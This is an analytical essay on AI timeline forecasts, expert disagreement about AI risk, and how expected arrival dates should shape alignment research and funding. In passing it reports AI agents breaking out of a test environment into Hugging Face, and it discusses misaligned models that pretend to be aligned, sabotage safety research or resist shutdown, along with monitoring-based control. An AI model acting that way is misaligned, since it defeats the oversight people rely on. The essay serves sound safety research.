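*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. It predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, at a pace that depends on people and institutions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

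"AI as Normal Technology," an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications. These advance at different speeds, so a better language model doesn't immediately improve hospitals. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and notes that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

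Prospect described two of their examples in June 2025. Hospitals have tried software that predicts conditions such as sepsis, but it often fails in real use. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Narayanan also cites factories' switch to electricity. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and working methods.

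These examples are better evidence for slow adoption than for slow progress in what AI can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI, from "impact takeoff", which is how quickly its effects grow in a particular domain. Bottlenecks in deployment matter much more for impact. Even if progress is continuous, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that less than a year passes between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them, and about a 60% chance that less than five years pass.

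Slow adoption is more reassuring about sudden unemployment than about a misaligned system. A hospital that is slow to buy software delays AI's effect on medicine, but it doesn't make the model in the developer's data centre any less capable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests in July 2026, so no customer had to adopt them first. Slow adoption also offers some protection against military domination, because an army still has to build and learn to use whatever weapons the AI designs.

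Besides expecting slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor think that "superintelligence", as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, but argue that the right precautions are very different if AI is a normal technology rather than something like a person. For catastrophic risks, they mainly recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This is a sensible policy if they are right about superintelligence, but it would be a poor defence against an AI that could do centuries of research in a few weeks.

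*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's case has significant flaws and that superintelligent AI may bring enormous changes, making work on governance and alignment urgent. It also suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. A commenter pointed out that Scott Alexander had already made a similar case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

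*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the name. Its author understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress over the next few decades towards something very like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. People moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and the author asks what they would do if machines took over mental work too. On this reading, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace of progress and still have described an unprecedented upheaval.

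The essay's policy conclusions are also narrower than its title might suggest. A legal scholar who reviewed it for Jotwell pointed out that its argument doesn't extend to laws on harms from current AI, such as deepfakes and job losses.

In a companion piece, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they find it difficult to reach a middle ground with people who share the worldview of *AI 2027* because the two sides start from fundamentally different assumptions about how technology affects society. Current evidence does little to settle which side is right. METR's estimate that work inside Anthropic has about doubled in speed is evidence of faster progress in software. It doesn't show that batteries or spacecraft are improving any faster, but someone who expects a fast takeoff wouldn't expect them to be at this stage. Ordinary progress in physical technology is therefore compatible with both a fast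 takeoff and none at all. It is better evidence against a slow takeoff that is already close to automating science, because such a takeoff should already have visible physical effects.

### A survey of AI experts

Cotra offers her explanation as a suspicion and cites no survey of sceptics' beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, looked for the beliefs that divide AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

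Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field had used a language model to extract objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, and chose the statements from those. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

The answers fell into two clusters. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to agree that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters are correlations between answers, and many respondents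 held some beliefs from each. Among respondents, 51% expected drives towards self-preservation, and 35% thought people could always turn an AI off.

In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and those who agreed also tended to hold several other sceptical beliefs. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

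The survey can't show how much expected dates contribute to the disagreement, because Field didn't ask when respondents expected AGI. The statement about AGI being too far away combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. The "timelines" in his results are answers to a question about when people *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to as fast as possible. Those answers correlated strongly with views about risk, which is unsurprising because people who think AGI is dangerous have a reason to want it later.

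Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the sample were familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

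This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of the correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, who learn these terms at work and may have chosen the work because they were already worried. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in some cases a warning by Stuart Russell or another author. The respondents' opinions hardly changed, although a few minutes' reading may not be a fair test.

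The survey's response rate was about 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part. The averages for safety researchers come from only about ten people.

### Eighty hours of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more thorough test of whether sceptics are just unfamiliar with the arguments. In April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to find out why they disagree. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on AI.

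In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the project, the worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues published a peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

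The two groups barely disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's final risk forecast by these figures puts the chance of catastrophe, if such AI arrives, at roughly 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Dividing medians is imprecise, but disagreement about whether such AI arrives by 2100 can't explain a gap this large. The groups may still have expected it in different decades.

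The two groups disagreed far more about what would happen afterwards. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics a median of 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said AI never would. Sceptics argued that even after AI could do 95% of cognitive tasks, many important ones would still need people, as has happened with driving. They also thought that physical skills would take longer than cognitive ones, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor later made some of the same points.

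### Whether the gap closes over a thousand years

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI in that period, and the sceptics gave 30%. This sounds as though the sceptics expected the same disaster several centuries later.

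However, the researchers had changed the outcome as well as the period. The longer forecasts covered extinction, but also the loss of half the human population and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. (The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.)

| Outcome and period | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 to 1 |
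| Any severe outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 to 1 |
| Any severe outcome, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 1 to 4 |
| Any severe outcome, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 1 to 20 |
| Any severe outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 to 1 |

Most of the fall in the ratio, from about 170 to 4.6, comes from adding the milder outcomes while keeping the deadline at 2100. Extending the deadline then lowers it to 1.3. The gap in percentage points, however, widens from about 20 to 27 with the milder outcomes added, then narrows to 10 with the later deadline.

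For the period up to 2200, adding the medians gives about 38% for the worried group and 20% for the sceptics, so the longer deadline closes part of the gap. But medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole span. Adding the medians for all three periods, instead of using the groups' direct answers for the whole thousand years, gives about 39% for both groups.

The study had no question about extinction alone after 2100, so it can't show whether the groups agree about extinction in the long run. Their forecasts up to 2100 suggest that they may not. When the sceptics imagined AI going badly, they mostly imagined widespread misery. They put 6.5% on very low well-being and about 0.06% on extinction from any cause, whereas the worried group put 3% on very low well-being and about 15.5% on extinction. The participants also had little confidence in forecasts this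 far ahead.

### Why the two sides didn't converge

The researchers looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptics would become much more worried if METR found these abilities, but they gave that only a 1% chance. In the July 2026 break-in, agents escaped from a test environment, but a yes to this question would also require evidence that they could copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

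Learning about other abilities would have mattered even less. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all after learning whether AI could solve novel mathematical problems. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress, as described earlier, but the sceptics in this study could accept that and keep their estimate of the risk.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the two groups reason. Sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. As a hypothetical example, if extinction requires five steps that each have a 25% chance, the total risk is about 0.1%. If survival requires five steps that each have a 95% chance, the risk of failure is about 23%. Both calculations multiply five plausible probabilities, and the results roughly match the two groups'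 forecasts.

A commenter on the Institute's summary thought the worried group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point to the historical record. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments any more reliable, and that an argument's failure to persuade people selected for their accuracy is strong evidence against it. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and nobody has shown that this skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

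### Dates, speed or alignment

Differences in values don't seem to explain much of this disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and concluded that they disagreed mainly about causal claims and predictions, not morals. Values matter more when people have to rank AI against other problems.

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the disagreement about risk in the Institute's study. Takeoff speed explains more, if it means the time from AI that can do nearly all cognitive work to AI that can overpower people. The worried group's and the sceptics' dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart, which supports Cotra's diagnosis. Their forecasts of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 also support it. The worried group's median probability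 was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than any worried participant.

But learning that such growth was coming would barely change the sceptics' estimates of the risk, and four of them wouldn't change theirs at all. One, whom the researchers call Flint, couldn't see the connection, saying that if AI caused extinction it would be through "major mis-alignment". In the worried group, six members said rapid growth would make them less worried and five said it would make them more worried. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so rapid growth would partly be a sign that people had kept control. The answers therefore don't show how anyone would react to a fast takeoff that people didn't control.

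The sceptic called Gus thought a superintelligent AI would have about a 15% chance of seeking human extinction, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5%. The other conditions, such as superintelligence arriving in time and people failing to stop it, must then have a combined chance of about one in thirty. Doubts about these conditions therefore lower Gus's estimate by a factor of about 30, compared with about 7 for doubts about the AI's goals. If Gus came to expect superintelligence within a decade, much of the factor of 30 would disappear, and the overall risk would depend much more on the 15%.

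Takeoff speed is therefore the best candidate to explain disagreement about AI disasters this century. Views about alignment probably come second, although they matter more for extinction than for milder harms. Field's clusters also suggest that many experts disagree about whether AI will have goals at all, which no forecast of speed would settle. This ranking relies heavily on the views of 22 people in spring 2023, who were chosen because they disagreed. Among Field's respondents, 42% still thought AGI was too far away to worry about, so timelines may explain more of the disagreement among AI researchers in general.

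## What timelines change in alignment research

Expected AGI dates explain little of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but they could still matter to someone who accepts the danger and has to decide what to work on. A researcher who expects AGI in two years might study the models that exist now, while one who expects it in forty might start with the theory of how any intelligent system comes to have goals. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) that the date makes much less difference to this choice than people assume.

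### Eighteen months and five years

Wentworth started from an estimate that it would take about 18 months to build the best current idea for alignment, run some basic tests and deploy it. He thought the true figure was probably under six months, but allowed for people's habit of underestimating how long projects take. When a reader asked where the 18 months came from, he said that relatively complicated software projects generally take about that long, and that a competent team that takes longer has usually run into an unsolved research problem.

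If AGI is less than 18 months away, alignment researchers should implement the best method they have. If it is further away, they have time to find a better one, and Wentworth thought they should spend that time improving their basic understanding. Experiments and engineering may be the best way to do that, so he didn't mean that everyone should do theory.

The alignment field can recruit a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study before making important progress, or an experienced person who can contribute now but is probably already close to their best. The arrival date of AGI affects this choice only if AGI might arrive within about five years. For longer timelines, Wentworth recommended investing heavily in recruitment and mentoring. By his reasoning, a researcher should do much the same thing whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away, though the difference may matter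 a great deal to humanity's chances of survival.

The 18-month figure is based on treating an alignment method as ordinary software, but checking that a method works on a system more capable than the people checking it may itself be an unsolved research problem. The argument still holds if the figure is off by a fairly large amount. When a commenter called sudo asked what would follow if implementation took five years, Wentworth replied that he would care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years and still hardly at all about the difference between 30 and 100. Another commenter, Jack R, suggested that AI might automate some of the work before AGI arrives. Wentworth said this would further shorten the period in which dates matter.

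When Wentworth wrote, most people who estimated timelines were very confident that AGI would not take off within 18 months, but that has changed. Lifland and colleagues now think AI may well surpass top human experts before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050. By Wentworth's rule, a researcher who believes the first forecast should probably build the best existing idea, and one who believes the second should look for a better one. The current disagreement is therefore partly about the short range in which he thought dates matter.

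### Which design researchers should prepare for

Daniel Paleka, another researcher, objected that the date is evidence of what AGI will look like. If AGI arrives within ten years, the first dangerous models will probably resemble current ones, but if it takes ten to thirty years, they may not. This matters for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, because findings about transformers might be useless for another architecture. Paleka thought the superposition hypothesis was the only insight from the interpretability papers Anthropic had published in 2022 with a chance of carrying over. The hypothesis holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

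Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters a great deal, and thought that evidence about it was the main benefit of work on timelines. But he thought that researchers should then study the architecture directly, because it largely determines when AGI arrives. He expected AGI soon if transformers are enough, and later otherwise.

Adam Jermyn replied with a case where the timeline influences the design rather than the reverse. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would be much further off whatever its design. The delay would give researchers time to discover more efficient designs that nobody could build today, so one of those would be more likely to reach AGI first. The slowdown in the *AI 2040* scenario could have a similar but milder effect, since ten extra years is long enough to invent a successor to the transformer. Wentworth had already said he would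 probably accept a narrower claim, that the time the current architecture needs to reach AGI affects whether another overtakes it.

When choosing alignment research, it is usually better to ask how AGI will be designed, as Wentworth advises, than when it will arrive. AGI could arrive late because automation is gradual or because a crucial idea is missing, and interpretability research from the 2020s is much more likely to apply in the first case. Jermyn is right, though, that a date can be informative in itself.

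Thane Ruthenis warned that following this advice might bring AGI closer. Evidence about which architecture will reach AGI first is also evidence about how to build it, and if a researcher published a good answer, companies could easily test it.

Sudo also objected that some ideas are worth developing only if there is plenty of time. Work on defining agency might be hugely useful, but only after years of effort, while better methods of confining an AI would be ready sooner but might gain a few weeks. Sudo compared this to self-driving cars. A company that wants an impressive demonstration soon might rely on special road markings and rules for individual cases, whereas one that wants a car to drive anywhere would develop a better learning system.

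Wentworth called this a crux between them. He expects the most important progress to come from solving problems that block many approaches at once, which would help both short-term and long-term plans. His work on abstraction began in agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, and he thought it might also help interpretability. He suspected that work useful to only one long-term plan was on the wrong track.

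This is a sensible test for choosing between theoretical projects, but his example relies on a benefit that had not yet been realized. Some results, such as a proof that a training method is safe, may also be of little use until they are complete. For those, the arrival date of AGI matters even if it is well over five years away.

The commenter jacob_cannell put the threshold at about ten years. He argued that scientists make the early, abstract contributions to a technology and engineers make the last ones. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their flyers. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it already exists, and it is probably unwise to begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, a researcher should perhaps become more of an engineer. The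 comparison works better for building AGI than for aligning it, because the theory needed to control a system may have barely begun when the theory needed to build it is finished.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tries to be ready for AGI to arrive early, because it doesn't know when AGI will arrive. The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop. One is the "uncertain timelines assumption", which holds that a broad range of dates is plausible, including some before the end of the decade ("short timelines"). The paper's threshold for AGI is AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

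They defend the assumption by pointing to how widely forecasts differ and how unreliable they have been. For example, surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Google DeepMind's researchers conclude from this that the company needs an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures it could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. It therefore works mainly on methods that fit into the way it already trains and runs its models.

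One of these is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. For instance, two copies of a model might each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. Another is robust training, which involves finding situations in which a model behaves badly and training it on them. If training fails and the model is misaligned anyway, the company wants to prevent serious harm by treating it like an untrusted employee. A system that uses little compute would monitor everything the model does and pass suspicious cases to a more capable system, and the model would have access only to the tools it needs.

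The company also studies interpretability, but Shah and colleagues say it is still at an early stage and can't yet do what they want, such as detect a misaligned model that is pretending to be aligned. Their plan leaves out agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal mathematical methods. They think these approaches might provide greater safety and deserve investment, but doubt the methods would be ready in time.

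Like the standard argument for starting early, the approach needs only a large enough chance that AGI will arrive early, even if it probably won't arrive by 2030. If AGI takes until 2050, some of the work will have been wasted, but that is a much smaller loss than having nothing ready if AGI arrives in 2029.

Safety research on current methods gives less protection if AGI arrives late and in a new form. Shah and colleagues expect current methods to continue, but they consider two ways they might be wrong. If progress with those methods stalls, much of their research will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller. If a new approach replaces them, many of their company's plans "will no longer be appropriate", and it will have to rethink them from the beginning. Byrnes expects this second case, and it worries him more than current models do.

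Shah and colleagues also deliberately put off some problems, including most of the new risks that superintelligence would bring. They expect AI's abilities to grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it, so researchers should see these risks coming and understand them better by the time they arise. This applies Hanson's case for waiting to part of the problem. But they think progress could become very fast in calendar time once AI does much of the research. People might then have only weeks to deal with a risk after they see it coming, so Shah and colleagues expect AI to do most of the safety research too.

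### Leaving unfinished theory to AI researchers

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that it is reasonable to work on ideas that would take human researchers decades to make practical, even if AGI is only a few years or months away. He reasoned that researchers could hand an incomplete agenda to AI systems and have them continue it. How well people can direct those systems depends on how well they already understand the subject. If nobody has worked on decision theory, for example, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to investigate.

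The argument applies especially to agent foundations, since interpretability and AI control (preventing harm from models that may be misaligned) are more likely to be useful soon anyway. Nesov also noted that his conclusion holds even if AGI is unlikely to arrive late. David Manheim agreed and added that people treat their most likely date as certain, so they undervalue research that would be useful if AGI took longer.

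In the discussion of Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI systems doing research will pursue an agenda only if the people running the leading companies, or the AI agents they defer to, think it is worthwhile. On this view, people working on theory should try to make it credible to those companies, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier.

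Wentworth disagreed, because no company is far ahead of the others and at least one will probably keep selling access to models close to the best. Theorists could then use those models themselves. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could speed it up. Ruthenis thought they might stop offering their best models to the public, perhaps because hackers could use them. He added that if progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean using a vastly weaker model.

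Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought half-finished theory was better than nothing but that short timelines probably reduced its value by a factor of ten. Working on it takes time away from current models and policy, and if the theory is mistaken, it could also lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. He suspected theorists might like the argument because it gives them a reason to continue what they were already doing. He didn't explain the factor of ten, but anyone who could do either kind of work does give up time for the other by choosing theory.

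A commenter called Haiku objected that people would be relying on an AI that is misaligned and untrustworthy. Shah and colleagues make a narrower version of this point. They distinguish an aligned model, which would try its best to align its successor, from a misaligned model that is only kept from causing serious harm by monitoring and security. There is no reason to expect the misaligned model to do good research, and sabotage of new research may be hard to detect. Nesov's plan therefore works only if people have already aligned the early AIs that do the research reasonably well, presumably with the short-term methods that compete with theory for time.

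### What automated researchers could do in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that do alignment research. They gave the agents ten faults to fix in smaller models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and checked its scores on several benchmarks before trying again.

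The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts and the people couldn't revise their ideas.

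Another part of the experiment bears directly on Nesov's argument. In 30 runs, the agents began from an idea that one of the human researchers had written, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

This experiment is weaker evidence against Nesov than it seems. Both groups had read the same survey of existing research, much of it presumably by people, so they differed only in whether they received one extra idea. Each fault also came with benchmarks that showed the agents whether they were making progress. A theory of agency has no such benchmark, and Nesov thinks human groundwork matters because someone has to decide which questions are worth asking. The experiment may be better evidence about the value of human ideas for fixing known faults in current models, and that value looks likely to fall.

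In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that a new model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", such as deciding which lines of research to pursue. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

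People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that people never make and so don't look for. Later experiments expose errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover an error only after deploying a dangerous system.

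They also worry about combining evidence whose errors are connected. Suppose each of three studies has a 20% chance of missing that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the studies are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But suppose half of each study's 20% comes from a shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that all three studies are useless if it is. The chance that all three miss the problem is then just over 10%. Copies of the same AI, with the same training, are likely to share many assumptions that nobody has noticed.

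Under Nesov's plan, an AI could therefore turn half-finished theory into finished theory that looks right but is wrong. The risk is probably smaller where people have already made the theory precise. Bowkis and colleagues say that proving a mathematical result has a clear standard of success, because experts can check the proof. Reviewers have much less to check in a vague idea about agency. Mis-Understandings, a commenter on Nesov's post, suggested that if AI assistance is coming soon, the most valuable things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work.

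Human theorists may have slightly longer than other researchers before AI automates their work. David Africa tentatively estimates that AI will automate well-defined mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months after it automates experimental machine learning.

People who accept that automating alignment research could go wrong disagree about how much to rely on it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks people should try extremely hard to make it work, because making superintelligence safe might take an enormous amount of research in very little time. *How hard a problem is alignment?* roughly guesses that the work is 10–20% done and likely to be late, but rejects leaving AGI to align itself unsupervised. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

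### Theory for early arrival

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the paper with Bowkis, thinks theory is worth doing now whether or not AI can finish it. He co-founded Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that experiments on today's models may not reveal what happens once AI is more capable than people. Researchers can already describe that situation mathematically, or design small experiments that reproduce one of its difficulties. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, so he considers this work urgent.

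Irving's example of an unexpected failure comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind model that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. He grants that more capable models may apply what they learn more widely, but doesn't want to depend on it.

Irving also described an experiment on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A debater could win by giving a long, complicated false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere. Irving said that nobody has a good solution, and two AI systems might get into the same position. Because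 the experiment used human debaters, researchers learned of a possible weakness in debate without waiting for the AI systems it was meant for.

It is hard to divide alignment research into theory for late AGI and experiments for early AGI, because some theory could be useful much sooner than other theory. Theoretical work that reveals a flaw in a method companies are about to use could be valuable within months, whereas a complete theory of agency might take decades.

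### Work that takes a generation

Some ways of preparing for AGI are feasible only if it arrives late. One is enhancing human intelligence, which is the hope of the researcher whose median forecast for AGI is about 2075. If making a genetic method safe and acceptable takes 10 years, and the first children it helps need another 25 to grow up and train as researchers, the programme would produce its first alignment researchers in about 2061.

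The Forecasting Research Institute's experts in effect give a little over a 50% chance that AGI will arrive before then, which would make the programme too late. On the 2075 researcher's own figures, that chance is only about 20–35%. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 has almost no reason to start the programme. Wentworth's claim that 10, 30 and 100 years call for the same decisions is true of ideas that people can implement in 18 months, but not of a programme that has to wait for children to grow up.

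Nesov's argument also doesn't justify such a programme if timelines are short. AI might finish a half-written proof overnight, but it couldn't make a ten-year-old into an experienced researcher. The argument does apply to data that take a long time to collect. A commenter called avturchin applied it to research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for decades. The more records they collect now, the more an AI could use later.

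Another objection to enhancing human intelligence is that even greatly enhanced people probably couldn't think as fast as a superintelligence, although they wouldn't need to if they solved alignment before anyone built one. Some of them might also use their abilities to build AGI sooner. Still, if AGI were forty years away, people would have time to try making alignment researchers more intelligent as well as advancing the research itself.

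### One choice under three dates

Suppose a researcher is choosing between studying the insides of current models and working on agent foundations. The table shows what each argument implies for that choice if AGI arrives in 2, 10 or 40 years. The entries are inferences from the general arguments, since none of these people considered exactly this choice.

| Argument | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 40 years |
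|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Whichever improves understanding faster, but prepare to build the best existing idea within months | Whichever solves problems that hold up many approaches | The same as for 10 years |
| Paleka and Jermyn | Interpretability, since AGI will probably resemble current models | Interpretability, with more attention to findings that could apply to other designs | Theory, unless current designs seem likely to last |
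| Nesov | Either, since AI could continue the theory | Either, with the theory further advanced when AI takes over | Theory, which people might finish themselves |
| Shah and colleagues | Interpretability, after methods that are ready now, such as monitoring | Much the same, with more room for long-term research | Theory becomes much more attractive if early arrival is ruled out |

The arguments differ most on what to research if AGI arrives in two years. Paleka's reasoning favours interpretability, and Nesov's makes theory a reasonable choice as well. Irving would add theory that tests the methods companies plan to use. If AGI is forty years away, most of the arguments favour theory or findings that don't depend on a particular design. Wentworth would ask which work helps the most approaches, whatever the date.

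Researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing when AGI will arrive. As a simplified example, suppose AGI will arrive either early, with a current design, or late, with a new one. Interpretability is worth 10 units if AGI is early and nothing if it is late. Theory is worth 10 units if AGI is late. If unfinished theory keeps a tenth of its value when AGI is early, as Charbel-Raphaël's estimate suggests, interpretability is the better choice if the chance of early AGI is above about 53%. If AI can continue the theory well enough for it to keep half its value, that threshold rises to about 67%.

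A researcher who thinks early arrival has a 60% chance should therefore study interpretability in the first case and theory in the second, even though their timeline is the same in both. Nobody yet knows which case is more realistic. To help find out, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes, code and other records of a completed research project and comparing how well they and human researchers continue it.

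## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

The researcher at the end of the last section had two projects and two possible dates. A foundation with a hundred million dollars to spend on AI safety has many more of both, but it can use the same method. For each period in which AGI might arrive, it asks how likely that period is and how much good a project would do if AGI arrived then. It multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results:

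V = p(1) × L(1) + p(2) × L(2) + …

Here p is the probability that AGI arrives in each period, and L is the project's leverage, the good it does if AGI arrives then. A forecast gives only the probabilities, so a project that would help in an unlikely period can be worth more than one that would help in a likely period.

### Why planning for the median year fails

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord divided by US presidential term, is a convenient example. Its median fell in the next term, though Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. The table compares three projects, and all its leverage values are invented.

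| Project | Current term (28%) | Next term (35%) | Term after that (13%) | Later (24%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for current models | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5.1 |
| A campaign for laws under the next president | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Training new researchers | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 5.5 |

The campaign has the lowest expected value of the three options, even though it does the most good if AGI arrives in the next term. A foundation that planned for the median year would choose it, but there is a 65% chance that AGI arrives at some other time, when the campaign does much less.

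Training has the highest expected value, but the foundation shouldn't necessarily spend everything on it, because the first million dollars spent on a project usually does more good than the fiftieth. If the numbers in the table measure what each doubling of a project's budget achieves, the best split is proportional to the expected values, which gives 34% to monitoring, 28% to the campaign and 38% to training. Ord's own distribution is much broader and uses a different threshold. A rough reading of it gives the four periods 10%, 20%, 15% and 55%. With the same leverages, training would then get about 58% and the other two about 21% each, so changing the forecast moves a lot of money but still leaves every project with some funding.

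These are shares of total spending by all funders, so if other foundations already put most of their money into monitoring, this foundation should put more of its money into the other two.

Actions aimed at early arrival can also do harm if AGI arrives late. In one discussion of how to plan for short timelines, a commenter was extremely worried by risky gambles that look good only to someone overconfident about the date. For example, a publicity stunt might do 10 units of good if AGI arrives within three years and 5 units of harm, through lost trust, if it doesn't. The stunt is worth doing only if the chance of early arrival is above one third, but someone whose median estimate is within three years, and who treats it as certain, will ignore the possible harm.

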